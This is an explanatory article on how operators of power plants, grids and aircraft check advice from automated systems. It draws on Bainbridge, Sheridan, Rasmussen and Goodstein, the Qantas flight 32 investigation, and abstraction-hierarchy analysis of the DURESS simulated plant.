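# How human operators can check machine-generated advice in supervisory control

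## What an operator must judge when a machine gives advice

In supervisory control, a computer runs a process while a human sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Operators of power plants and electricity grids work this way, and air traffic controllers and airline pilots increasingly do too. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, divided the human's role into six jobs: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, noticing when it fails or finishes, stepping in during emergencies, and learning from the experience.

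In many supervisory control systems, a computer also proposes what to do next. Advice, or a recommendation, is a specific action that a machine proposes and a human can accept, reject or replace. The adviser is the program that produces the advice, whether that is a set of rules, a planning algorithm or a learned model.

An air traffic controller may have two airliners at the same height on converging courses. A program predicts that they will pass too close in eight minutes and recommends that the northern one turn 15 degrees left. The controller can pass the instruction to the pilot, ignore it, or choose a different turn. Under management by exception, which some designs use, the program would send the instruction itself after perhaps thirty seconds unless the controller vetoed it. Doing nothing would then count as agreement, and the controller would have only those thirty seconds to check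 the advice.

Before agreeing, the controller would want to know whether the advice is valid, meaning that it rests on correct data and a fitting model and would serve the system's purposes if followed. Here, the radar positions must be right, the program's assumptions about wind and turning speed must fit these aircraft today, and the turn must keep the two apart without sending either into a thunderstorm. Quality is how good a valid recommendation is compared with the other valid actions. If turning the southern aircraft to the right would be just as safe and burn less fuel, the program's advice is valid but mediocre. Quality doesn't apply to invalid advice, such as a fuel-saving turn that the program computed from a wrong altitude.

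### Checking a machine that decides better

Bainbridge (1983) gave the best-known statement of the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on process plants and flight decks. She pointed out that companies install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working. To check this, the operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like. In a batch process, where the variables must follow a particular course over time, this takes special training or displays.

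If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person, over more dimensions and by more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at a higher level whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when the computer was brought in because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, since it is then unclear what standard the operator should apply.

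In her paper, she argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own. In one study she cites, which Ephrath described in a 1980 talk, operators performed worse with computer aid than without it, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

Bainbridge's argument is strongest against checks of quality, because an operator who cannot compute the best action cannot tell whether the machine has found it. Validity is sometimes easier to check. A controller who would never have found the best of forty possible turns can still see that the one on the screen leads into a storm, because this requires knowing only the limits any turn must stay within. Bainbridge herself partly allowed for such checks. She wrote that where operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria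 they can follow, and work at a rate they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the result cannot trace back through the steps to find where the disagreement begins.

### Two models of one process

Sheridan's diagrams of supervisory control help clarify such a disagreement by showing two models of the same process. One is the operator's mental model, which nobody can inspect directly. The other is a computer model, made of equations or if-then rules, inside what Sheridan called the decision aid. Both models draw on measurements of the process, though not necessarily the same ones. For example, the computer may read sensors that nobody in the control room looks at, while the operator may know that a fitter has dismantled one of the pumps.

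Sheridan measured the knowledge in a model by how much it reduces uncertainty about the plant's state. If a plant can be in sixteen states and all are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. A model that gives one state a probability of 1/2 and two others 1/4 each still has 1.5 bits of uncertainty, so it holds 2.5 bits of knowledge. A model that gives a single state a probability of 1 holds all 4 bits. The measure doesn't depend on whether the model is right, so an adviser or an operator can be completely specific and still be wrong.

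For agreement Sheridan used the word calibration, meaning how closely what one person or machine expects matches what a second one expects, or matches the truth. One of his measures of poor calibration is the relative entropy,

C = Σ q log(q/p),

where p is the probability that the model under test gives to each state and q is the probability in the reference. Suppose that a tank level is falling on the display. The operator thinks a leak and a faulty gauge equally likely, while the computer's model puts 90% on the gauge. With the operator as the reference and logarithms to base 2, C is about 0.74 bits. If the computer's model gives the leak no probability at all, C is infinite. Sheridan thought this made sense, because no amount of evidence can revive a possibility to which a model gives zero credibility. A program is in that position with any fault that its designers left out.

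The computer's advice can be wrong even when operator and computer are well calibrated to each other, because both may be relying on the same broken gauge. When they disagree, the operator learns that at least one of their models is wrong, but not which. In either case, the operator needs to check the advice against something not already built into either model, such as a separate measurement, a law of physics or the view out of the window.

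### Why the conclusion alone is not enough

*Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, which Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) wrote at Risø, the Danish national laboratory, discusses what operators need to settle such disagreements. They start by observing that three parties control a plant: the operators, the automatic system, and the designers, whose earlier decisions are built into the automatic system and the operators' training. The designers cannot foresee the right response to every disturbance, so they need someone on site who can take over competently. Rasmussen and Goodstein describe the operator's work in a rare event as completing the design for that case.

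Designers can try to leave less to complete by defining typical events, such as a small or a large break in a steam pipe, working out the countermeasures for each, and storing these as instructions under the event's name. But real events vary more than the categories do, and the equipment available depends on maintenance schedules and on mistakes in earlier repairs, so an operator who followed the instructions exactly would be unreliable. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, some engineers wanted to store the diagnosis as well, in procedures that lead from symptoms to actions and in programs that look up advice in tables of alarms. Rasmussen and Goodstein thought that both risked giving trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong answers in rare ones, and that operators would therefore lose confidence in them. Operators already know what to do in frequent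 situations and need help in rare ones, where the designer's categories fit worst.

They gave no measurements for this claim, but a small test that Sheridan describes shows something like the pattern. Frank Laritz, then a master's student, developed an expert system (a program that applies an expert's if-then rules) to find faults in a network of resistors. It got all nine of the simple cases right: eight in which one resistor had failed and one in which none had. When two resistors failed together, the best of three ways of combining the rules identified one of the pair in 18 of 28 cases. When a single resistor failed only partially, the best score was four out of eight. Sheridan commented that such a system cannot do very well on multiple or partial failures if the expert's knowledge did not come from experience of them. A resistor network is very different from a power station, but the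 problem is unlikely to get easier with size.

Operators need to know the assumptions and preconditions behind a stored answer, and the designer's reasons, to notice when the answer does not fit. Rasmussen and Goodstein found that plants give operators much better information about causes than about reasons. Engineering manuals explain how a component works and how its failure affects the functions that depend on it, but they seldom explain why the designers chose one arrangement over another. The reasons lie in company practice or one designer's preferences. An operating company that asks its supplier for them may find that the person who knew has moved to another position and that somebody has to search the minutes of old project meetings. Missing reasons matter most when an operator in a critical situation has to consider overriding an interlock, a device that blocks an action under conditions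 the designer thought unsafe. Rasmussen and Goodstein would place causes and reasons together on an abstraction hierarchy, a map of the plant that runs from its purposes down to its equipment.

They proposed giving operators working versions of the designer's models instead of conclusions that the designer had drawn from imagined events. The computer would compare sensors with one another, check readings against steam tables and mass and energy balances, and show where the plant departs from its normal state. It would do so in neutral terms, without recommending an action, and the operators would set the priorities. The advantage over event categories is that mass and energy balances hold even in events that nobody foresaw. They acknowledged one weakness, that support for planning depends on the computer having the actual positions of valves and switches. They also thought real systems would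 have to combine all the approaches, including stored advice.

### When there is no time to judge

Some failures, such as those in a pressurised water reactor, happen within seconds, which is too fast for an operator to weigh reasons. Bainbridge held that designers must provide a reliable automatic response to these failures, whatever it costs. If they cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. She considered manual shutdown good enough where the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For the cases in between, she suggested that operators might gain time by using responses they have practised very often on a realistic simulator.

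Rasmussen and Goodstein made the same exception to their own argument for cases where reaction times are very short or the consequences very serious. In those cases, designers should automate the protective action or require operators to follow an emergency procedure strictly. This works only if measured values can define the event and a reliable sequence of actions exists for it.

Strict procedures also guard against a confident wrong diagnosis. *Diversion due to fuel imbalance and engine shutdown* (2024), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes such a case. On a flight from Perth to Adelaide in October 2021, the crew of a Boeing 737 received a warning that the left and right fuel tanks held unequal quantities. The imbalance arose because a crossfeed valve had stayed open since a fuel transfer before the flight. The crew shut down an engine unnecessarily, and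 more freedom to interpret the warning would hardly have helped them. The ATSB said the incident showed the importance of following checklists diligently.

Rasmussen and Goodstein doubted that, in practice, fast events can be left to automatic protection and slow ones to human judgement. Designers are seldom fully confident in a protection system, so they instruct operators to watch that it acts properly and to intervene if it does not. To judge when to override it, operators need the whole background of the decision, including the reasons for the protection. Procedures have the same problem. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

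### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010 an Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney as Qantas flight 32, with 469 people on board. About four minutes after take-off a turbine disc in the inner left engine burst. The ATSB's investigation report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), describes how fragments went through the left wing and its fuel tank and damaged about 650 wires. The hydraulic, electrical, fuel, braking and flight control systems all lost some function. The aircraft landed back at Singapore an hour and three quarters later, and nobody on board reported an injury.

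The advice in the cockpit came from the electronic centralised aircraft monitor, or ECAM. It uses programmed rules to detect abnormal conditions, ranks them by importance, and displays a procedure for the most important one, line by line. Airbus expects pilots to complete each procedure before starting the next. The five pilots in the cockpit, three more than the aircraft needs, took about 50 minutes to get through the initial procedures.

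The pilots checked some of what ECAM told them before acting on it. The A380 has two hydraulic systems, Green and Yellow. All the damage the pilots knew of was on the left, where the Green system was, and the engines on the right, which power the Yellow system, were still running. Yet ECAM was showing faults in the Yellow system as well, so the pilots wondered whether the damage had affected ECAM itself. About nine minutes after the engine failed, they called up the engine display page, and two minutes later the hydraulics page. They discussed what they saw for some time, decided that ECAM was probably working, and carried out the procedure.

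Airbus later told the ATSB that every ECAM message had matched an actual condition of the aircraft. The pilots' reason for doubt was sensible but incomplete, since debris had also cut wiring in the belly, well away from the left wing. Their check was also less independent than it may have seemed, because the hydraulics page is itself an ECAM display, and a fault in the common source could have affected both the messages and the page.

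The pilots treated the fuel messages differently. ECAM produced a series of them, but the pilots chose not to start any further fuel transfer because they were unsure that the system was intact. By then the second officer had looked out from the cabin and seen a trail of fuel about half a metre wide coming from under the left wing. Airbus's statement that the messages were valid does not bear on this decision. A message can correctly report that a tank is out of balance while the action that goes with it is unsafe, because the action assumes that the pipes and tanks are sound. The pilots had no proof that a transfer would do harm, but they knew it relied on this assumption and could not confirm it.

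The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and it continued recording during the long wait on the ground after landing, which overwrote this part of the flight. The investigators reconstructed it from other recorded data and the pilots' memories, so some details may not be exact. The pilots followed most of the checklist that ECAM displayed, and the ATSB found that they had acted in accordance with standard procedures.

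### Five ways for advice to be wrong

Faults in advice start in different places, and what would expose one kind may say nothing about another.

The data may be false. When debris damaged the power cables of Flight 32, a contactor (a heavy-duty electrical switch) correctly opened to protect the distribution system, but the monitoring system registered it as still closed. Airbus attributed the error to residual current and announced new software that would measure closer to the contactor. Operators can detect false data by looking for conflicts with a source that does not share the fault, such as a second sensor of a different type, a report from someone who can see the equipment, or a physical balance. If the instruments show more water flowing into a tank than out of it but the level falling, either the tank is leaking or an instrument is wrong.

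A program can also have correct data but apply a model outside the range for which it works, as in the landing calculation on Flight 32. The pilots used a program to check whether the runway at Singapore was long enough. They entered nine failed systems and the aircraft's maximum landing weight of 391 tonnes, although the aircraft was about 41 tonnes heavier. The program returned "no result" because the calculated landing distance was longer than the runway. Oddly, when they entered the actual, higher weight, the program calculated that they could land with 100 metres to spare.

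The program calculated a longer landing distance for a lighter aircraft, although a heavier one should need more runway. The ATSB traced this reversal to a safety margin in the program. At or below the maximum landing weight, the program applied the margin once for each failed system, which meant nine times in this case. Above that weight, it applied the margin only once. With one or two failures, the difference might have gone unnoticed. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the 4,000-metre runway, and Airbus later calculated that it could have stopped in 2,300 metres with maximum braking throughout. An operator can detect such a fault if the program shows the conditions for which its model holds next to the present ones. Otherwise, the operator can change one input and check whether the answer moves in the direction that physics requires. The output "No result" gave the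 pilots neither kind of evidence.

The program's goal may be wrong or, more often, incomplete. Sheridan thought talk of optimal control with real people and real processes was mostly nonsense, because operators can rarely, if ever, state precisely what they want. He described experiments by a doctoral student, Leon Charny, in which a person picks a few points that a path should pass through and the computer works out the best route between them. Sheridan expected that a person reviewing the route might find it foolish or notice that it ignored a constraint they had taken for granted. Checking the sensors would not reveal this problem, since every number in the calculation can be right. The operator has to see which goals and limits the program took into account and how the action would affect those it left out, such as noise over a town or the reserve that a power grid needs for the evening.

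Advice can be valid when the program computes it and invalid a minute later. For instance, the northern aircraft in the example above may have begun to descend, making the turn unnecessary. To detect this, an operator needs to know how old the data behind the advice is and whether the values it depends on have since changed. A warning that disappears may still apply. Airbus's training manual allowed pilots to treat an ECAM message as no longer applicable once it had disappeared, but on Flight 32 nearly all the warnings reset shortly after the engine failure and returned 27 seconds later.

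Finally, the advice may call for something that the equipment cannot do. The pilots of Flight 32 followed the procedure for discharging a fire extinguisher into the damaged engine. They tried each of the two bottles twice, but never received confirmation that either had discharged. After landing, they switched off the outer left engine, but it kept running. They learned this from the fire commander on the ground because nearly all their displays had gone blank. The engine ran for about three hours until firefighters stopped it with foam. Before an action, the operator can check the state of the valves, pumps, wiring and power supply that it needs. Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted displays that show the possible configurations of equipment for each function and mark which are available, taking maintenance into account. After an action, the operator has to check its effect, because a switch in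 the "off" position shows only what the pilot has asked for.

### Advisers in control rooms today

ECAM and the landing program worked by rules and formulas that engineers had written. More recent advisers search for a solution to the current situation, so the old complaint about stored answers applies to them less directly. They still depend on data, a model and a goal, and on equipment that will carry out the actions they recommend.

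In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) identify GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool that an electricity transmission system operator has deployed in its control room. The claim comes from a research paper, not an operator's or regulator's record, though some of its authors work for the grid companies TenneT and RTE. GridOptions searches for a range of good but different options and shows evidence for and against each, rather than recommending a single action to accept or reject. This is meant to draw on the operator's expertise and reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on the machine. GridOptions is still an exception, as engineers who have to relieve an overloaded line mostly explore remedies by hand, using simulations and their own experience.

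Railways have made more progress with conventional software. The Swiss Federal Railways use a control system that monitors traffic in real time and suggests ways to reroute trains, and the German railway has an automatic assistant for dispatchers.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an air traffic control system in which humans still bear ultimate responsibility for safety. Some of the tools they review support controllers during the day's traffic. Others plan traffic flows and staffing up to seven days ahead, which leaves people ample time to review the recommendations. In 1984, Sheridan had already noted plans for computerised decision aids in nuclear plants, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues do not cover.

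## Mapping the process by purpose, function and equipment

The abstraction hierarchy gives an operator a description of the process that does not come from the adviser. Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted to place causes and reasons on this hierarchy. It maps a work domain (the controlled process with its purposes, physical laws and equipment) on five levels, from purpose at the top to physical form at the bottom. The map leaves out who or what controls the process. If a valve can pass at most 10 kg of water a second, that limit applies to both an operator and a program. Analysts call such a limit a constraint, whether it comes from physics, equipment or purpose.

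*The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) applies the method to DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a small simulated plant. Two streams of water, each with a pump and three valves, can supply either or both of two reservoirs, and each reservoir has a heater. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C, while supplying as much water from each as outside users demand. The operator can adjust the valves, pumps and heaters, but each change takes effect after a delay. Heating an empty reservoir damages it, and spilling water can also cause damage.

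Vicente and Rasmussen thought a diagram of the pipes with a reading beside each component was inadequate. It would show the operator all of this equipment and how the parts connect, but the operator has to plan in terms of what the parts do together.

### Building the map

The analyst starts by setting a boundary. In DURESS it contains the pumps, valves, heaters and reservoirs, but not the demand for water, because the operator has to meet that demand and cannot change it. A badly placed boundary hides faults. For example, if the map begins at the pumps, it omits the supply that feeds them, and an operator who follows it will look for a broken pump when the supply has run dry.

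The analyst next lists the plant's purposes, at the level of functional purpose. These should be specific enough to check, such as "40 °C, within these limits" rather than "warm water". The analyst also has to write down the limits on how the plant may achieve its purposes. Vicente and Rasmussen mention several for DURESS, including not spilling or boiling the water, but leave them out of their diagram. Such limits are worth including in a map used to check advice, because the adviser's goal may omit them.

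The level below, abstract function, holds the laws that govern the process. In DURESS these are the conservation of mass and of energy. The volume of water V in a reservoir changes only through the difference between the flow in and the flow out:

dV/dt = (W_in − W_out) / ρ,

where W is a flow in kilograms per second and ρ is the density of water. The energy balance has the same form but two sources, because both the incoming water and the heater bring energy in:

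dE/dt = (energy in with the water) + (heater power) − (energy out with the water).

A third equation gives the temperature, T = E / (ρcV), where c is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree.

Some domains are constrained by rules as well as physics. Bijsterbosch's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Ecological Interface Design* (2015), distinguishes physical constraints in air traffic control, such as aircraft performance, from intentional ones, such as the rules for keeping aircraft apart. An aircraft can break a separation rule but cannot exceed its performance limits, so the map should make clear which kind of limit it shows.

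The generalized function level covers the standard processes that use the laws, such as supplying, storing, removing, heating and cooling water. Physical function covers the equipment that performs these processes, including its settings and capacities. Physical form, the bottom level, covers the equipment's location and appearance. The table shows the levels of DURESS beside Rasmussen and Goodstein's examples, which are mostly from power plants.

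| Level | In DURESS | In a larger plant |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Water at the set temperatures, and enough of it to meet demand | Production requirements, limits on risk and on dangerous releases |
| Abstract function | Balances of mass and energy | Balances of power and inventory |
| Generalized function | Supplying, storing and removing water and heat | Heat transfer in cooling circuits, steam tables |
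| Physical function | Pumps, valves, heaters and reservoirs | Charts of a pump's pressure, flow and speed |
| Physical form | Layout and appearance of the components | Spatial arrangement of the plant |

The last step is to test the links between levels, which analysts call means-ends relations. The answer to why something is there should be on the level above, and the answer to how it works should be on the level below. In DURESS, asking why there is a heater leads up to supplying heat, then to maintaining the energy in the reservoir, and then to keeping the water at 40 °C. Asking how at each step leads back down to the heater.

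The test is most useful when an answer is missing. For example, an analyst may ask why DURESS has two streams when one can feed both reservoirs. Neither the temperature nor the demand fully explains the second stream. It lets the plant keep working when a pump fails or a valve blocks, so the list of purposes should include supplying water during a fault. If the analyst asks "how" and finds no answer, either no equipment performs the function or the equipment is missing from the map.

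These links are different from those between a whole and its parts, though the two are easy to confuse. A water stream consists of three valves and a pump, but the stream is not the reason for having the valves. Vicente and Rasmussen treat parts and wholes as a separate dimension, so an operator can look at the equipment stream by stream or valve by valve without changing level.

Analysts rarely work straight through from top to bottom, although that order is convenient for explaining the method. For a plant based on new technology, Rasmussen and Goodstein expected designers to go back and forth between purposes, functions and equipment.

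### Side effects that the links expose

One piece of equipment often serves several functions, and a function may depend on several pieces of equipment. These links help an operator find side effects that a machine's recommendation may not account for.

In DURESS, the goal for volume depends only on the mass balance, but the goal for temperature depends on both balances, because temperature is energy divided by the amount of water. Suppose a reservoir holds 1,000 kg of water at 40 °C, and an adviser recommends adding 250 kg at 10 °C to meet a coming rise in demand. With the heater unchanged, the temperature falls to 34 °C. Heating the water, however, does not change the volume. The operator should therefore settle the volume before the temperature, and should question advice that reverses this order. Vicente and Rasmussen expected operators to learn the order faster with a display based on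 the map. They cite an experiment on a similar system by Moray, Lootsteen and Pajak, in which most participants had worked it out after 12 trials.

The two reservoirs also affect each other because they share the streams, so opening a valve to one may reduce the flow to the other. This link results from a design decision, unlike the link between volume and temperature, which follows from what temperature is. The designers could have given each reservoir its own stream, but then neither stream could have taken over when the other failed.

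### Tracing causes upwards and reasons downwards

Rasmussen's rule for using the map was that people should explain failures from the bottom up and proper functioning from the top down. A failure begins with a physical change that no purpose explains. For example, a crack in a DURESS reservoir lets water escape, which reduces the stored mass and energy, and eventually the reservoir can no longer meet demand at the right temperature. An explanation of proper functioning starts from the purpose. The plant must deliver water at 40 °C, so it needs a certain balance of energy. Maintaining that balance requires a source of heat, which is why there is a heater.

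Rasmussen and Goodstein add that a state is a fault only in relation to what somebody intended. A closed valve is a fault if its stream should be feeding a reservoir, but it is correct if the stream is on standby. A program that has only the valve's position cannot determine which case applies.

Advice usually involves both kinds of explanation. Suppose an adviser recommends raising the heater setting because the water is too cold. The operator can check the reason by following the links up from the heater to the temperature goal, and the diagnosis by asking what physical change could have lowered the temperature. By the equation for temperature, either the energy has fallen or the volume has risen. If the volume has risen, the operator should look at the flows of water before touching the heater. If it hasn't, the operator can compare the energy going in with the energy going out, and then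 the two sources with each other. The operator can ignore much of the plant at every step.

The map also helps operators decide what to do first. In a serious disturbance, Rasmussen and Goodstein would have operators start at the top, judging whether production and safety require switching the plant to a safer state. Next, they would consider whether other equipment can take over the lost function. Finding the root cause generally comes last, unless operators need it to understand the situation. A recommendation to inspect a pump may therefore be correct but badly timed if the plant should be shutting down.

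### A tank whose instruments disagree

A hypothetical example shows how the map can help with a single decision. Water flows through a tank. The inflow meter reads 10 kg/s, the outflow meter reads 6 kg/s, and the level gauge shows a constant level. An adviser that uses only the flow meters predicts an overflow and recommends cutting the inflow by 4 kg/s.

By the mass balance, the tank should be gaining 4 kg/s, or 240 kg a minute, and the level should be rising. It appears not to be, so at least one reading is false or water is leaving by a route that nobody measures. The balance alone doesn't settle which. Assuming a single fault that accounts for the whole mismatch, there are four possibilities:

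| What is wrong | True inflow (kg/s) | True total loss (kg/s) | Change in the tank now (kg/s) | Change after following the advice (kg/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge stuck | 10 | 6 | +4 | 0 |
| Inflow meter reads 4 too high | 6 | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| Outflow meter reads 4 too low | 10 | 10 | 0 | −4 |
| Leak of 4 kg/s | 10 | 10 | 0 | −4 |

If the level gauge is stuck, the tank is filling and the advice is right. In the other three cases the level is steady, and the recommended cut would drain the tank at 4 kg/s. A tank holding 2,400 kg would be empty in ten minutes, and a heater like those in DURESS might then damage the tank.

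The operator can decide whether to accept the advice by checking a second, independent reading of the water level. A pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank could provide this reading, because the pressure there depends on the depth of the water and not on the mechanism of the gauge. The operator should accept the advice if the pressure is rising and reject it if the pressure is steady, even before finding out whether the cause is a faulty flow meter or a leak.

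A second inflow meter would be less useful. If it read 6 kg/s, it would show that both the first meter and the advice were wrong. But if it read 10 kg/s, the operator would still have to choose between a stuck gauge, a false outflow reading and a leak, which call for different decisions.

The larger the tank's floor area, the longer the operator has to watch the second level reading. In a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres, 240 kg of water raises the level by 12 cm in a minute, which is easy to see. In a tank with a floor area of 50 square metres, the level rises by only about half a centimetre, which waves or sensor noise may hide.

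Without a second level sensor, the operator could test the gauge by reducing the inflow by 1 kg/s. If the level was steady before, the reading should start to fall on a working gauge but won't move on a stuck one. The test carries little risk if there is still room in the tank, but it takes time and works only if the valve responds properly.

The operator can also use the energy balance to check the inflow meter without a second meter. Suppose the water enters at 10 °C, the heater supplies 840 kW, and the tank has settled at a steady 30 °C. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kJ, so the inflow must be 840 / (4.2 × 20), or 10 kg/s. At 6 kg/s, the water would have settled at about 43 °C. This calculation assumes that the water mixes well and that the tank loses little heat through its walls, but it doesn't depend on the outflow, the level or any leak.

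### Which sensors the operator needs

The tank example shows why a display that includes a balance needs a separate measurement of each term. Many plants don't have all of these measurements, and a program can calculate the missing values. Suppose the tank had no outflow meter, and the program calculated the outflow from the inflow and the change in level. With an inflow of 10 kg/s and a constant level, it would display an outflow of 10 kg/s. The numbers would always balance, even if an instrument was broken. If the level gauge was stuck, the tank could fill up while the display still showed equal inflow and outflow.

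Separate measurements of inflow, outflow and level are enough to reveal a mismatch. To tell which decision is right, the operator also needs the second level sensor, which should work on a different physical principle and preferably have its own power supply and signal path. To use the energy balance as well, the display needs both water temperatures and the heater's actual power, not just its setting. It should also show each valve's measured position beside the commanded one, together with the flow through the valve. Vicente and Rasmussen give the example of a blocked valve in DURESS, which the operator can recognise because the setting is open but the flow is zero.

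Process engineers already make checks of this kind. An article in the trade magazine Control Global describes comparing a measured flow with the change in level of the downstream tank, and using mass and energy balances around a distillation column. According to the article, advanced control engineers have used similar methods for decades to validate laboratory measurements and on-line analysers. The abstraction hierarchy adds a systematic way to identify the checks a plant needs. *Work Domain Analysis of a Pasteurization Plant* applied it to a plant that heats food products, to see how unreliable or faulty sensors would affect the information reaching the operator.

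### False data on a convincing display

An ecological interface is a display that makes the constraints of the work domain directly visible. If its data are false, it may give a clear and convincing picture of a state the plant is not in.

Bijsterbosch sets out arguments for and against displays that show how several measurements should relate to one another. Such displays give operators a chance to notice when the measurements don't relate as they should, but their clarity may also lead operators to mistake the displayed state for the real one. Some control engineers would avoid this problem by leaving it entirely to a program to detect sensor faults by comparing the readings with a reference model. Bijsterbosch objects that the model may fail for unanticipated faults, and that an operator who has had no part in the checking will then be poorly prepared to take over.

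Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments on Pasteurizer II, a simulated pasteurisation plant. In their experiment, which Bijsterbosch summarises, they paired each display with instruments that were either maximally or only minimally adequate for the operator's needs. Participants diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and maximally adequate instruments. Minimally adequate instruments hurt performance more with the ecological display than with the conventional one. With these instruments, participants who used the ecological display did slightly worse than those who used the conventional one, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

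*The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (Reising, 1999), a dissertation that Sanderson supervised, gives more detail about where the sensors were. Showing higher-order information, such as balances, appeared to help diagnosis in general when it came from dedicated sensors. When the program derived it from measurements elsewhere in the plant, the ecological display still helped people detect failures and reason about them, but their diagnoses were less accurate. Sensor failures did not noticeably harm steady-state control with either display. On average, neither display was better for diagnosis or control.

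These results do not show that an ecological display either protects operators from bad data or keeps them from noticing it. The loss of accuracy with distant sensors fits the tank example, where a calculated outflow hides the mismatch that the operator should see. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not isolate it. A designer who cannot afford a sensor for some term should at least mark the displayed value as calculated and show which measurements it comes from.

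Noisy sensors may be less of a problem than misleading ones. In an experiment with a later version of DURESS, participants using an ecological display reached their targets faster than those using another display, at every level of noise the researchers added to selected sensors. They also overshot less often and for shorter periods. But this experiment measured how well people controlled the plant, which they can do without knowing which sensor is faulty. Participants in all these studies controlled or diagnosed a process themselves, so the studies did not test whether the same displays help people judge a machine's recommendation.

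A display can also fail because the analyst left something off the map. Vicente and Rasmussen illustrate this with an imaginary machine for tying shoes, which the operator runs by typing commands and reading meters of each lace's position. If a lace breaks, its tension would be the most useful thing to know, but nobody thought to measure it. Besides the conservation laws, Vicente and Rasmussen rely on the fact that the original design limits the means of dealing with a fault. In the tank, the balance reveals a leak that nobody put on the map, because the numbers stop adding up, but it doesn't show where the water is going.

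Vicente and Rasmussen also held that analysis should determine the content of a display, and that experiments should decide only its visual form. Reising's findings suggest that this claim needs qualification. In the analysis, a balance is the same information whether its terms come from nearby or distant sensors, but people diagnosed failures less accurately in one case than in the other.

### Whether to map the automation too

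On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed while approaching Amsterdam. Amelink's Delft doctoral thesis, *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis* (2010), opens with the Dutch Safety Board's finding that the pilots had no information about how the failed left radio altimeter affected the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust. The only indication of the wrong autothrottle mode was the word "RETARD" on the primary flight displays. A map of only the aircraft's flight, with its speed, height and energy, could not include the link between the altimeter and the autothrottle.

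However, putting the automation on the same map makes the map harder to read. Amelink found this when he analysed the Total Energy Control System, which flies an aircraft automatically by managing its energy. An aircraft has energy from its height and from its speed. Engine thrust adds to the total, while the elevator, a control surface on the tail, converts one form into the other. A change meant to affect height therefore also affects speed, unless the system coordinates throttle and elevator.

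Amelink mapped the system's design onto an abstraction hierarchy, which let him show the reasons for its features. But he had to search for a suitable interpretation of the levels, and the map held so many constraints that they obscured the principles of energy management. Grouping some functions together made these principles visible again but left out other parts of the design.

Amelink's solution was to separate the control problems and give each its own abstraction hierarchy. For a system of small unmanned aircraft, he arranged six of these hierarchies in layers, from flight and flight control up through "aviate" and "navigate" to the mission of one aircraft and the joint mission of several. Automation on one layer changes what people and programs can do on the layers above it. For instance, once an autopilot can hold a course, planning a route no longer involves moving the control surfaces.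 Amelink reported that this arrangement could cover a much larger problem than a single hierarchy. It helped him understand where the aircraft system's complexity came from, but did not in itself make the system simpler to design.

The process should have its own map, so that the operator can check a recommendation against limits that don't depend on the adviser. This is compatible with Amelink's idea of a shared representation, in which the operator and the automation work from the same domain constraints. A second map, linked to the first, should show which sensors the automation uses, which equipment it moves and under what conditions it changes mode. If the analyst gets a constraint wrong in a shared map, however, both the operator and the automation will rely on the error.

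### Another method, and what the work costs

*Methodology Comparison for Designing a Decision-making Support System* (Reitsma, Van Paassen and Mulder, 2019) compares ecological interface design with applied cognitive work analysis as ways to design a system that would help airline pilots make decisions in flight. Applied cognitive work analysis replaces the five-level hierarchy with a functional abstraction network, which connects goals to the functions that support them without fixing the number of levels. The analyst uses this network to work out which decisions people have to make, then what information each decision requires, and then how the display should present it.

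Reitsma and colleagues preferred applied cognitive work analysis on both points they compared. They found its network more flexible and easier to extend to flight operations, where many systems interact, and they liked its step-by-step route from the network to display requirements. Their comparison covers the designer's work, so it does not show which method would help pilots more. The abstraction hierarchy deliberately omits tasks and decisions, which keeps it valid for situations that nobody planned for. The extra steps in applied cognitive work analysis address this omission, because a designer still has to decide what an operator needs to see when a recommendation arrives with half a minute left to answer it. Based on his experiments, Reising similarly suggested adding a formal analysis of operators' activities to the design of ecological displays.

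Either method takes a lot of work. *Work Domain Analysis of a Pasteurization Plant* describes building a thorough hierarchy for a complex system as a large task, with very few detailed examples in print at the time. Organisations can get more out of this effort by using the analysis for more than a display. DSTO's *Work Domain Analysis* (2005), a report by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, describes several major defence projects that used cognitive work analysis, the wider method that includes the abstraction hierarchy. Analysts used it in one project to define training needs for F/A-18 fighter aircraft, and have also used it to evaluate competing design proposals.

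Two competent analysts may produce different maps of the same plant. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that the choice of levels depends on the observer's knowledge and interests, although some levels may seem natural for a given system. Analysts may also disagree about what belongs in the work domain. Amelink concluded from a study of sailboat racing that the domain included the crew's performance, because tactics and strategy depend on how well the crew can handle the boat. He noted that this contradicts the original formulations of the method, which leave people out.

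Analysts can handle such disagreements by trying both maps on the same set of faults. In the tank example, one analyst might list "preventing overflow" as a purpose while another treats it as a limit on storage. The difference is harmless as long as the operator can get from either map to the mass balance and a second level sensor. If only one map includes the leak, the analysts need to add it to the other before anyone designs the display.

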